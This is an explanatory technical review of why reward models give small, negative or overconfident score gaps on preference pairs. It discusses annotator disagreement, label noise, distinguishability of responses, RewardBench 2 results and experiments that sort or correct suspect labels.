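Ordinary mistakes could produce shares of this size. Suppose every pair has a better response and each annotator independently picks it 90% of the time. Three annotators would then disagree on 27% of pairs, and four on 34%, before removing the cases where every preference was slight. The two datasets' shares aren't directly comparable, because a larger group of annotators is more likely to include a dissenter.

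The researchers therefore read the diverging pairs. They drew up a list of causes from 100 random examples in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
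|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
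| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Some prompts have pairs of responses that sensible people would rank differently. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust database server, while the other displays a command prompt for the user's input.

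Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The examples make this plausible, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Its error category covers faults in the responses, such as invented facts, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. No category covers annotators' own slips, such as reading too fast or clicking the wrong button, and the two texts wouldn't reveal one. The researchers also classified only pairs on which annotators diverged. Responses often differ in length and format even when annotators agree, so we can't tell from the frequencies how much more common those differences are when annotators disagree.

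### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separate responses too much on pairs that divide people, although the usual complaint is that they separate responses too little. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's label separately. For each held-out pair, they calculated the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer the response the model scored higher. This probability can't fall below 50%, because it is always for the higher-scored response, even when most annotators preferred the other one.

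| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

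On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels assigned slightly higher average confidence to diverging pairs than to pairs where nobody opposed the majority, corresponding to score gaps of 1.37 and 1.30. Its confidence was highest where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, diverging pairs got somewhat smaller gaps than agreed pairs, but larger gaps than ties. A model trained to predict the 1-to-5 ratings behaved similarly, with predicted ratings that differed by 0.81 on agreed pairs, 0.71 on diverging pairs and 0.83 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

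Majority labels explain part of this confidence. If 75% of people favour a response, a majority of three annotators will favour it 84% of the time, so merging their votes into one label raises the ideal score gap from 1.10 to 1.69. Training on every label removes this effect, and it lowered confidence on all types of pairs. But on MultiPref, confidence stayed almost equal for diverging and agreed pairs, at 66.3% and 66.9%.

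The figures for ties can rise above 50% without any systematic preference. If a model's score gaps on tied pairs were scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.85, the response with the higher score would lead by 0.68 on average, which matches the 66.3% on MultiPref. Noisy scores alone can therefore make a reward model appear to have a clear preference in this test.

Random annotator error could also explain the similarity between agreed and diverging pairs. Suppose each annotator has a 10% chance of making a mistake on any pair. A diverging pair would then be an ordinary pair on which someone made a mistake, and a perfect reward model would give it the same score gap as any other. But if random error were the only cause of disagreement, the text would not help predict which pairs annotators disagree on.

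### Scores that include the spread of opinion

To test whether such a prediction is possible, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the scores different people would give each response. From these, the model calculates a distribution for the difference between two responses' scores, which it uses to forecast the annotators' labels. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the forecast close to the actual mix of labels. During training, the model also treats the two scores as more strongly correlated when more annotators called the pair a tie, since people tend to judge similar responses alike.

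When the two responses in a pair have equal mean scores, the model's forecast depends on the standard deviation of the score difference. It predicts about 90% ties if the standard deviation is 0.3, but 13% ties and 31% significant preferences for each response if it is 3. A Bradley-Terry reward model would give a gap of 0 in both cases, even though people are indifferent in the first and sharply divided in the second.

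To flag diverging pairs, the researchers took the distance between the two means and subtracted a multiple of the two standard deviations. A low result suggests that people will disagree. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small score gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, here the probability that the method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one.

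A small score gap did not help identify the pairs that divided people. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Nemotron, a much larger published reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref, so its gaps tended to be wider on the pairs that divided people. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref, a gain of 0.16 over the Bradley-Terry model, and ordered responses about as accurately (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2 it scored 0.582. A separate model that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2, also about 0.16 above the Bradley-Terry model, but its accuracy was 2 points lower.

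These results suggest that random slips are not the only cause of disagreement, because the text contains information about which pairs diverge. But 0.615 is a modest score. Given one diverging pair and one agreed pair, the model would identify the diverging one about six times in ten. It might also be detecting pairs that are hard to judge, where people make more mistakes, rather than pairs where their tastes differ.

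AI judges were no better at recognising when annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard judging prompt on the same types of pairs. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. The difference was larger on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57.3% of disputed pairs and 64.6% of agreed ones. Replacing several annotators with one such judge would hide much of the disagreement before reward-model training began.

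If the training data record only which response won, adding a standard deviation to each score leaves the scale of the scores undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted winning probabilities unchanged. A small difference with little disagreement therefore fits the data as well as a large difference with a lot of it. In *Diverging Preferences*, the fixed thresholds for ties and slight preferences set the scale. An earlier version of the method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, has no such thresholds and ignores ties, which may be one reason its accuracy on MultiPref was only 53.3%.

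As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose recording whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response might have a 90% probability of exceeding the first and a 30% probability of exceeding the second. If its quality follows a normal distribution, the thresholds lie 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and 0.52 above it. The thresholds are 2 units apart, so one standard deviation is 2/1.80, or about 1.11, and the mean is about 0.42. Preference datasets rarely contain such labels, so the researchers generated them with other reward models or AI judges. The resulting standard deviations therefore depend on those sources and don't directly measure how much people differ.

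### Responses that are hard to tell apart

People may also change their preference because the two responses differ little. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) studied whether two language models' outputs for a given input can be told apart. They call their measure "separability", but "distinguishability" is a safer name here because the measure describes texts, not reward scores.

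The calculation starts with five outputs from each model for the same input. A text-similarity metric, scaled from 0 to 1, compares every output with the others from the same model and with those from the other model. Distinguishability is then

δ = max(similarity within model A, similarity within model B) − similarity between A and B.

For example, if A's outputs have an average similarity of 0.8, B's 0.6 and outputs from different models 0.3, then δ is 0.5. If all the outputs are much alike, with values of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, δ is only 0.05. It is also 0.05 if each model's outputs vary so much that the values are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. Individual outputs then look very different, but you can't tell from the differences which model wrote them. The formula uses the larger of the two internal similarities because one model with a recognisable habit is enough to tell the two apart.

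Ghosh and colleagues then hired 30 people to compare summaries of news articles and dialogues. For each source text, a rater saw five pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair from each of two models, and could pick one or express no preference. Three raters judged each text, and there were 50 texts for each of four combinations of models and datasets, which gave 600 sets of five ratings. A set scored zero for consistency if the rater favoured each model at least once. Otherwise, its score was the share of the five pairs on which the rater had a preference.

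Raters were more consistent when distinguishability (δ) was higher. When δ was 0.2 or less, most sets were inconsistent. At about 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent in all four combinations. On 100 news articles, raters preferred the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. This is a strict test because, ignoring ties, a rater who favours one model on 86% of pairs will do so five times in a row only about 47% of the time.

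A rater who switches between models hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the five pairs contain different summaries and each model may have written the better one some of the time. The study therefore shows how much a judgment about two models depends on which outputs people see. When a reward model is trained on pairs from a single language model, those pairs lack the systematic differences that made the raters consistent, because comparing a model with itself gives a δ of about 0 by definition. Some individual pairs will still differ a lot in quality.

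AI judges showed a similar pattern but were slightly less consistent on average. They were inconsistent when comparing two similar models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, even where δ was high. They also always favoured GPT-3.5 over the older FLAN-T5-XXL, while people sometimes preferred FLAN-T5-XXL. The human study covers only English summaries from models that are now old, so the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 may not apply to other tasks.

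The researchers also used δ to weight comparisons when calculating Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses. They multiplied the effect of each comparison by 2/(1 + exp(−6(δ − 0.4))), which is 0.46 when δ is 0.2 and 1.72 when it is 0.7. The ratings moved closer together, though the researchers describe this as a pilot.

### Error or taste

The best evidence for error would come from people who disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their personal details. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, though with so few comparisons that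 difference could be due to chance.

Since the same person gave both answers, differences in taste between people can't explain the changes. If slips are independent, 68% agreement means that each judgement matches the person's settled preference 80% of the time. The implied slip rate of 20% is probably somewhat too high, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change, and some participants may have changed their minds. Choice-blindness experiments test the stability of preferences in another way, by secretly swapping the response a person picked.

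In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, replacing one labeller's choice with the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If people all agreed on 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, single labellers would also agree with researchers 72% of the time, but voting wouldn't help. If 83% of people favoured the better-liked summary in every pair, voting would raise agreement from 72% to 78%. The actual gain is close to the second case, so most of these pairs probably had a clear favourite. The gain doesn't show whether the minority made mistakes or had different tastes.

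Whether disagreement is treated as taste or as error makes a large difference to the scores. Suppose 90% of people have a settled preference for response A, and every judgement has a 20% chance of being a slip. The score gap that matches people's settled preferences is 2.20, but only 74% of the labels favour A. Treating all the disagreement as taste gives a gap of 1.05, while treating it all as error implies that everybody prefers A and that the gap should be as wide as the model can make it.

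The evidence suggests that annotators disagree both because their tastes differ and because they make random mistakes. Differences in taste can't explain all the disagreement, because individual annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. Random mistakes can't explain it all either, because it is partly predictable which pairs will divide people. More careful labelling should remove some of the mistakes and so widen some of the narrow gaps between preferred and rejected scores. On pairs that divide people, however, *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models still confidently favour one response, which is a bigger worry than overlap.

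Clearer instructions can reduce disagreement from both confusion and personal taste, because they tell people which criterion to apply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that AI annotators matched human labels more often when people guided them, and more often still when they also saw relevant examples. The paper also reports that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. It gives no measurements for this, but it would mean that divided labels can do more harm than shrinking the gaps between scores.

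Separating error from taste on a particular pair of responses would require several annotators to judge the pair at least twice each. If annotators repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they disagree because of taste. If they contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, the disagreement is mostly noise or indifference.

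## Measurements of score gaps in trained reward models

Annotators disagree about many pairs, so even a good reward model will produce some small and negative score gaps. Several teams have run trained reward models on labelled pairs and recorded how often the chosen response scored higher, and in some cases by how much. Their results show which kinds of pairs have small gaps much more clearly than they show whether the label, the pair or the model causes them.

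### Accuracy by strength of preference

In 2023, while building its Llama 2 chat models, Meta asked annotators to write a prompt, compare responses from two versions of the model and pick one. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested both on pairs held back from each batch of annotations.

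| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

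When annotators strongly preferred one response, each of Meta's two reward models usually gave it the higher score on the kind of pair that model was built for. When the preference was negligible, both did little better than chance. Meta trained the models with a margin term that required wider score gaps for stronger preferences, which may have slightly increased this drop in accuracy.

The training loss predicts some decline. Meta's annotators also agreed more often on the clearer pairs, and a pair that divides annotators has a smaller ideal gap and a lower maximum accuracy. If all the pairs in a column had the same gap and the gaps fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, an accuracy of 80.7% would correspond to a gap of 1.43, and 54.7% to a gap of 0.19.

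But a poor model could also score 54.7% on pairs with a clear favourite. If annotators split 55/45 on each pair, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect is about 55%, which it gets by always ranking the more popular response higher. If they split 90/10, a model would reach 54.7% by ranking the favourite higher only 56% of the time. Meta's table doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

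The table includes one comparison in which both models judged the same texts with the same labels. On helpfulness pairs with a significant preference, the safety model was 64.6% accurate and the helpfulness model 80.7%, so the difference of 16 points must come from the models. On pairs with a negligible preference, the two models were only 2.5 points apart. Either the responses in these pairs differ little in helpfulness, or neither model had learned to detect the difference. Meta also found that accuracy was still rising with more data and larger networks, so its models could probably have improved further.

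The safety data show how a dataset can end up with many close pairs. The chosen response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of the safety pairs. In the rest, both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so annotators had to choose on other grounds.

### Gaps in public preference datasets

A reward model can also score responses in datasets that other people labelled. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to score every response in five public datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, a version of HelpSteer, and a collection of programming examples called Code-Preference-Pairs. Developers use these datasets for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

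In the first four datasets, FsfairX scored the chosen response higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues call the remaining pairs misaligned and suspect that many labels are arbitrary or wrong. They report similar conclusions from a second reward model.

The agreement rate can't establish that the labels are at fault, though they may well be. A rate of 75% could result from perfect labels and a reward model that is right 75% of the time, from the reverse, or from both being right about 85% of the time and making their mistakes independently. A second reward model doesn't help much in telling these cases apart if it was trained on similar data and makes similar mistakes.

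Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs. The researchers suggest that missing features and syntax errors are easy for both people and reward models to detect.

They also plotted histograms of the score gaps, which show only paired overlap. TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback had wide distributions that extended well into positive values. Code-Preference-Pairs had some large positive gaps and many small ones, particularly where the two programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had more commentary. The gaps in HelpSteer clustered around zero.

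Djuhera and colleagues infer from the HelpSteer histogram that most of the dataset's pairs contain responses of similar quality, which would make the pairs weak training material. Language models improved less when trained on HelpSteer than on TuluDPO. One Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks rose from 50.1 to 50.4 with HelpSteer and to 54.0 with TuluDPO. However, HelpSteer is also much smaller, which could explain the smaller gains, and FsfairX would produce the same narrow histogram if it missed differences that the annotators saw.

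The study also found that chosen responses scored higher, on average, when the prompt was better written. The researchers took this to mean that poor prompts lead to poor responses, which may be true. But the scores of chosen responses include the prompt offset, so a reward model that gave lower scores to every response under a badly written prompt would show the same trend. Either way, datasets with prompts of mixed quality will have more overlap between chosen and rejected scores when the scores are pooled across prompts.

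### Correct and incorrect answers

Mathematics problems avoid some of the trouble with labels, because whether a numerical answer is right doesn't depend on people's tastes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They sampled several responses to each problem from one language model, scored them with a reward model, and marked each response correct if its final number matched the known answer. This can still mislabel a response, such as one that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, but these errors should be much rarer than disagreements between annotators.

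The scores of correct and incorrect responses overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the reward model is poorly calibrated for mathematical correctness and that a fair number of correct responses score lower than incorrect ones to the same problem. Divided preferences and careless annotators can't explain such cases, so most of them must be the reward model's mistakes.

Pukdee and colleagues built a test set by pairing a random correct response to each problem with the highest-scoring incorrect one, which is a severe comparison. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses to a problem are normally distributed with the same spread, and the correct ones average one standard deviation higher. A random correct response then outscores a random incorrect one 76% of the time, but it outscores the best of eight incorrect ones only about 36% of the time. A reward model's measured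 accuracy therefore depends heavily on how the test pairs were chosen.

The researchers then kept only the pairs in which the correct response outscored the incorrect one by at least 2 points. In these pairs, the correct responses averaged about 25 and the incorrect ones about 15, but the two histograms still overlapped heavily.

The filter sets a minimum score gap within each pair, which leaves no paired overlap. The remaining overlap must therefore come from differences in the general level of scores between problems, which the filter does not limit.

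Pukdee and colleagues don't report the spread of the scores. If each histogram is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, then with centres 10 points apart, the curves share 62% of their area, even though the reward model has ordered every pair correctly.

The researchers see the remaining overlap as a sign that the test set is "far from trivial". The test set may be hard for other reward models, but the histograms don't show this, because a reward model only has to compare responses to the same problem. The filter also selects pairs that one particular reward model gets right, so a second model's accuracy on them will partly measure how closely it resembles the first.

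### How the choice of pairs sets the gap

The same paper contains a theoretical result relevant to comparing score gaps. Developers often sample N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best as the chosen response, and take the rejected one from the others. Pukdee and colleagues worked out what a reward model learns from such data, assuming the judge never makes a mistake.

The simplest case is one in which the rejected response is a fresh random sample, drawn independently of the chosen one. The ideal score of a response is then the logarithm of how likely it is to be the best of N, divided by how likely it is to appear at all, plus a constant for the prompt. Let F be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than this one, so that F is 0.9 at the 90th percentile. When no single response is very likely, the ideal gap between two responses with shares F and F′ simplifies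 to

gap = (N − 1) × log(F / F′).

If the rejected response is the worst of N separate samples, the gap becomes

gap = (N − 1) × [log(F / F′) + log((1 − F′) / (1 − F))].

These formulas give quite different gaps for the same responses.

| Percentiles compared | Random rejected response, N = 2 | Random rejected response, N = 4 | Worst-of-N rejected response, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 1.61 | 4.83 | 6.59 |
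| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 0.29 | 7.19 |

When rejected responses are chosen at random, the score gap between a very good response and an excellent one is tiny, even though the judge can always tell them apart. Nearly all the separation in scores is among the poor responses. Using the worst response as the rejected one also spreads out the scores at the top of the range. The way training pairs are sampled can therefore give two excellent responses almost the same score, which a developer might wrongly blame on the annotators or the network.

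In practice, the chosen and rejected responses usually come from the same N samples. The better response is then always preferred, so the labels are unanimous and the ideal gap is infinite. The paper proves that if the scores have an upper limit, the fitted gaps approach the formulas' values as N grows. At N = 4, the formulas give only rough estimates.

### RewardBench 2

Public benchmarks let people compare many reward models on the same responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original RewardBench's pairs with sets of four responses, one chosen and three rejected. A reward model gets credit only if it gives the chosen response the highest score, so random scoring would be right about 25% of the time instead of 50%.

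The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. In five of its six parts, the chosen response is meant to be better for a reason that someone can check:

- Factuality has 475 prompts, with responses that two AI judges independently classed as accurate or inaccurate.
- Precise instruction following has 160 prompts with a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks which responses obey it.
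- Maths has 183 prompts, whose answers the researchers checked by hand.
- Safety has 450 prompts that a chatbot should answer or refuse according to written rules.
- Focus has 495 prompts, and the rejected responses answer a slightly different question.

The sixth part, Ties, has 102 prompts, each with several equally good answers. One is a request for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. A reward model earns part of its mark by scoring every correct answer above every wrong one. It earns the rest if the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores for correct answers.

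Suppose a reward model gives red 3.1, green 2.8, violet 2.0 and brown 1.2. It ranks all three correct colours above brown. But violet scores only 0.8 above brown, while red scores 1.1 above violet, so the gap between two correct answers is larger than the gap between a correct answer and a wrong one. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect this fault. Unlike most reward-model tests, Ties penalises a model for large gaps between answers that should score about the same.

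The table shows some of Malik and colleagues' published results, for five reward models and one AI judge. The first row has the highest average in their full table.

| Model | Average | Ties | Precise instructions | Focus | Factuality | Safety | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 | 66.3 | 98.4 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 77.6 |
| Databricks PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 | 50.6 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 92.9 | 74.0 |
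| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 79.5 | 81.1 | 61.9 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 89.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 83.2 | 37.2 | 95.4 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 69.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 | 46.3 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 92.2 | 73.2 |

These percentages aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. If the chosen and rejected scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a reward model that scores the chosen response higher in 76% of pairs will pick it out of four responses only 55% of the time. So some of the drop of about 20 points from the original RewardBench comes from having four responses to choose from instead of two.

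The results for precise instructions are the most informative about what causes the overlap. A program decided which responses obeyed the constraint, and the researchers checked by hand that obeying it hadn't made the chosen response worse in other ways. So differences in taste are unlikely to explain why a model with 27 billion parameters picked the right response only 37% of the time. The model either failed to detect the broken constraint or gave it too little weight against other qualities of the text.

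The Ties results show that a reward model can rank responses well and still get the sizes of its score gaps wrong. The small Skywork model in the last row averages 77.1 on the other five parts, compared with 73.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model in the row above, but it scores 21 points lower on Ties.

### Training data and unfamiliar responses

A reward model's training data affect which differences between responses it learns to recognise, and it can only separate responses by those differences. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two collections of preference pairs. The best model trained on the Tulu collection scored 75.4% on Factuality and 76.2% on Focus, while the best trained on the Skywork collection scored 62.5% and 92.3%. Combining the collections gave 74.3% and 90.7%, close to the better result on both. The test responses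 and their labels were the same throughout, so the low scores with a single collection mostly reflect what the reward model had not learned.

Accuracy also depends on the starting network. On the Skywork collection, reward models built from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reached 71.6% on Maths, compared with 66.7% for the Llama version. The Qwen model is better at mathematics, and this ability appears to carry over to the reward model. This helps explain why more labels may fail to separate correct from incorrect solutions if the network can't follow the steps.

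Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model changes and its responses no longer resemble those in the reward model's training data. It therefore collected new comparisons from its latest Llama 2 models before each round of training. On Meta's helpfulness pairs, OpenAssistant's public reward model had an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 63.2% for Meta's own. Unfamiliar responses may account for some of this difference, but the OpenAssistant model was also much smaller.

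### Surface features and competing objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for causes inside the network. They trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each using the helpfulness pairs, the harmlessness pairs or both. The models came from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and were small by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

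The models trained only on helpfulness appear to have relied on surface features. The original RewardBench includes adversarial pairs from a test called LLMBar. In these pairs, the worse response looks helpful but doesn't do what the prompt asked. The models scored the better response higher in only 21% to 41% of pairs across the four adversarial sets, compared with 61% of ordinary LLMBar pairs and the 50% expected from random scores. Most of the adversarial pairs therefore had score gaps with the wrong sign, which is a worse fault than gaps that are too small.

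The models trained only on harmlessness did much better on the adversarial sets, at 64% to 74%. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive responses. But the same models preferred the better response in only 16% to 18% of pairs in two sets of ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, so they may instead have given low scores to anything that looked helpful. That would improve accuracy only on pairs where the helpful-looking response is the worse one.

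Other benchmarks test for such biases directly. RM-Bench, for instance, varies the style and length of responses to see whether this changes a reward model's scores.

Training on both objectives lowered accuracy. In the smallest SmolLM2 network, with 135 million parameters, the models trained on one objective reached about 70% on held-out pairs of the kind they were trained on, while the model trained on both reached 64%. The loss shrank to about 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. It did not shrink steadily with size in the GPT-2 family, but the SmolLM2 results suggest that the conflict may be mild in the far larger networks that companies use.

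The models trained on both objectives also gave scores closer to zero, even on pairs they ordered correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova describe this as a loss of confidence and separability. Some compression is expected under this loss when a model is less accurate. If every pair had the same gap, an accuracy of 70.5% would correspond to a gap of 0.87, and 64.4% to a gap of 0.59. Scores closer to zero are less separable only if the gaps shrink more than the spread does.

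To find out how the network stores the two objectives, the researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Setting these neurons to zero in the harmlessness models cut accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it cut accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. In both kinds of model, the scores of preferred and rejected responses moved closer to zero. Neurons with high activations contribute a lot to the output, so removing them would probably shrink the scores whatever the neurons represent. The opposite effects on the two kinds of task are better evidence that these neurons are related to the objectives.

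The two sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. In the models trained on both objectives, silencing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Silencing neurons in only one set lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

The researchers then copied the activations of the shared neurons from a single-objective model into a model trained on both objectives. They scored each task +1 if the helpfulness and harmlessness activations changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average score on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04, compared with +0.09. This is fair evidence that the two objectives compete for the same neurons in judgements about harm, but very little evidence that they do so in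 other judgements.

### Label, pair or model

A score gap of 0.1 doesn't show whether the responses are equally good, the network missed a real difference, or noisy training labels shrank the gap. A gap of −0.1 could also mean that the pair is mislabeled.

Looking at more pairs narrows the possible explanations for overlapping scores only when there is other evidence. An answer key rules out most bad labels, and if another reward model does better on the same pairs, the first could have done better too. Many pairs have no answer key and every reward model does poorly on them, so neither kind of evidence is available.

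Djuhera and colleagues also built a new DPO dataset, UltraMix, from pairs in which FsfairX scored the chosen response higher, adding rules about prompt quality and task balance. UltraMix was 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but all eight language models they tested did better with it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average. This fits their view that many of the discarded labels were bad. But they also changed the prompts and the mix of tasks, and found that no single filter was enough, so the result doesn't show that removing bad labels caused the improvement.

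## Experiments that change or sort the labels

The UltraMix results don't isolate the effect of bad labels. A cleaner test keeps the prompts and responses the same and changes only the labels. Some researchers have looked for labels that seem wrong and corrected them. Others have corrupted labels on purpose and measured how the scores changed.

### Ten reward models score their own training pairs

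For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. All ten started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained on the same pairs, each in a different order. Each model then scored the pairs it had trained on, and the researchers averaged the ten score gaps for each pair.

The average gap was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though every model had trained on labels favouring the chosen one. Many more pairs had average gaps only slightly above zero. In one of these, the user wanted help with a running routine, both responses asked what kind, and the average gap was 0.003. At the other extreme, a user asked for a singer's home address. The chosen response refused, the rejected one complied, and the average gap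 was 9.16.

Agreement on HH-RLHF is low enough that we would expect about a quarter of the pairs to be mislabelled. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed 63% of the time. If every pair has a better response and errors are independent, this means that each person picks the better response 75.5% of the time. About 24.5% of the labels would then favour the worse response, and a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would give those pairs a negative gap.

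As an outside check on the gaps, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label held-out pairs, which they sorted into groups of 500 by average gap. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative gaps, where the reward models' scores most strongly contradicted the original labels.

### Training on a tenth of the data at a time

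Wang and colleagues next split the training pairs into ten equal groups, ordered from the most negative average gap to the most positive, and trained a new reward model on each group. They tested all the models on the original labels of the held-out pairs.

The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than random guessing. Models trained on the next two groups, whose gaps were around zero, were about 50% accurate. The other six groups produced useful models, but the group with the widest gaps did not produce the best one. On that group, training loss quickly fell towards zero while loss on held-out pairs rose. The researchers suggest that these pairs contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning much about quality.

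When the researchers reversed the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, accuracy on the held-out pairs improved markedly. They conclude that most of the original labels in those groups were wrong.

This conclusion is partly circular, because the reward models that sorted the pairs were trained on the same labels. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but three quarters of annotators prefer short answers and one quarter prefer long ones. All ten reward models learn to score short answers higher and give negative gaps to the pairs that the minority labelled. A new model trained only on those pairs learns to score long answers higher and gets about 25% of the held-out pairs right. Reversing the labels raises this to 75%. So the experiment would give the same results if the suspect labels were honest minority opinions.

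Averaging ten models removes the effects of data order but doesn't help much with this problem. The models share a starting network and a dataset, so they tend to have the same biases. The standard deviation of the gap across the ten models was 0.22 for the running-routine pair and only 0.99 even for the address pair.

GPT-4's labels are better evidence because GPT-4 didn't learn from these ten models. They make it unlikely that the negative gaps are just quirks of the reward models. But in the example of short and long answers, GPT-4 would also disagree with the minority's labels if it shared the majority's preference. Its agreement with the reward models therefore doesn't show whether a label is a mistake or an unusual preference.

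### Correcting suspect labels

Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats each label as probably rather than certainly right. With a smoothing parameter α, the loss on a pair becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(score gap) − α log σ(−score gap).

For a pair with one label, the label-smoothed loss is lowest when the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses is log((1 − α)/α), where α is the smoothing weight. This gap is 2.20 when α is 0.1, whereas the standard loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Training with smoothing on the tenth of the data with the widest gaps considerably improved accuracy on held-out pairs, so a better reward model can have narrower gaps.

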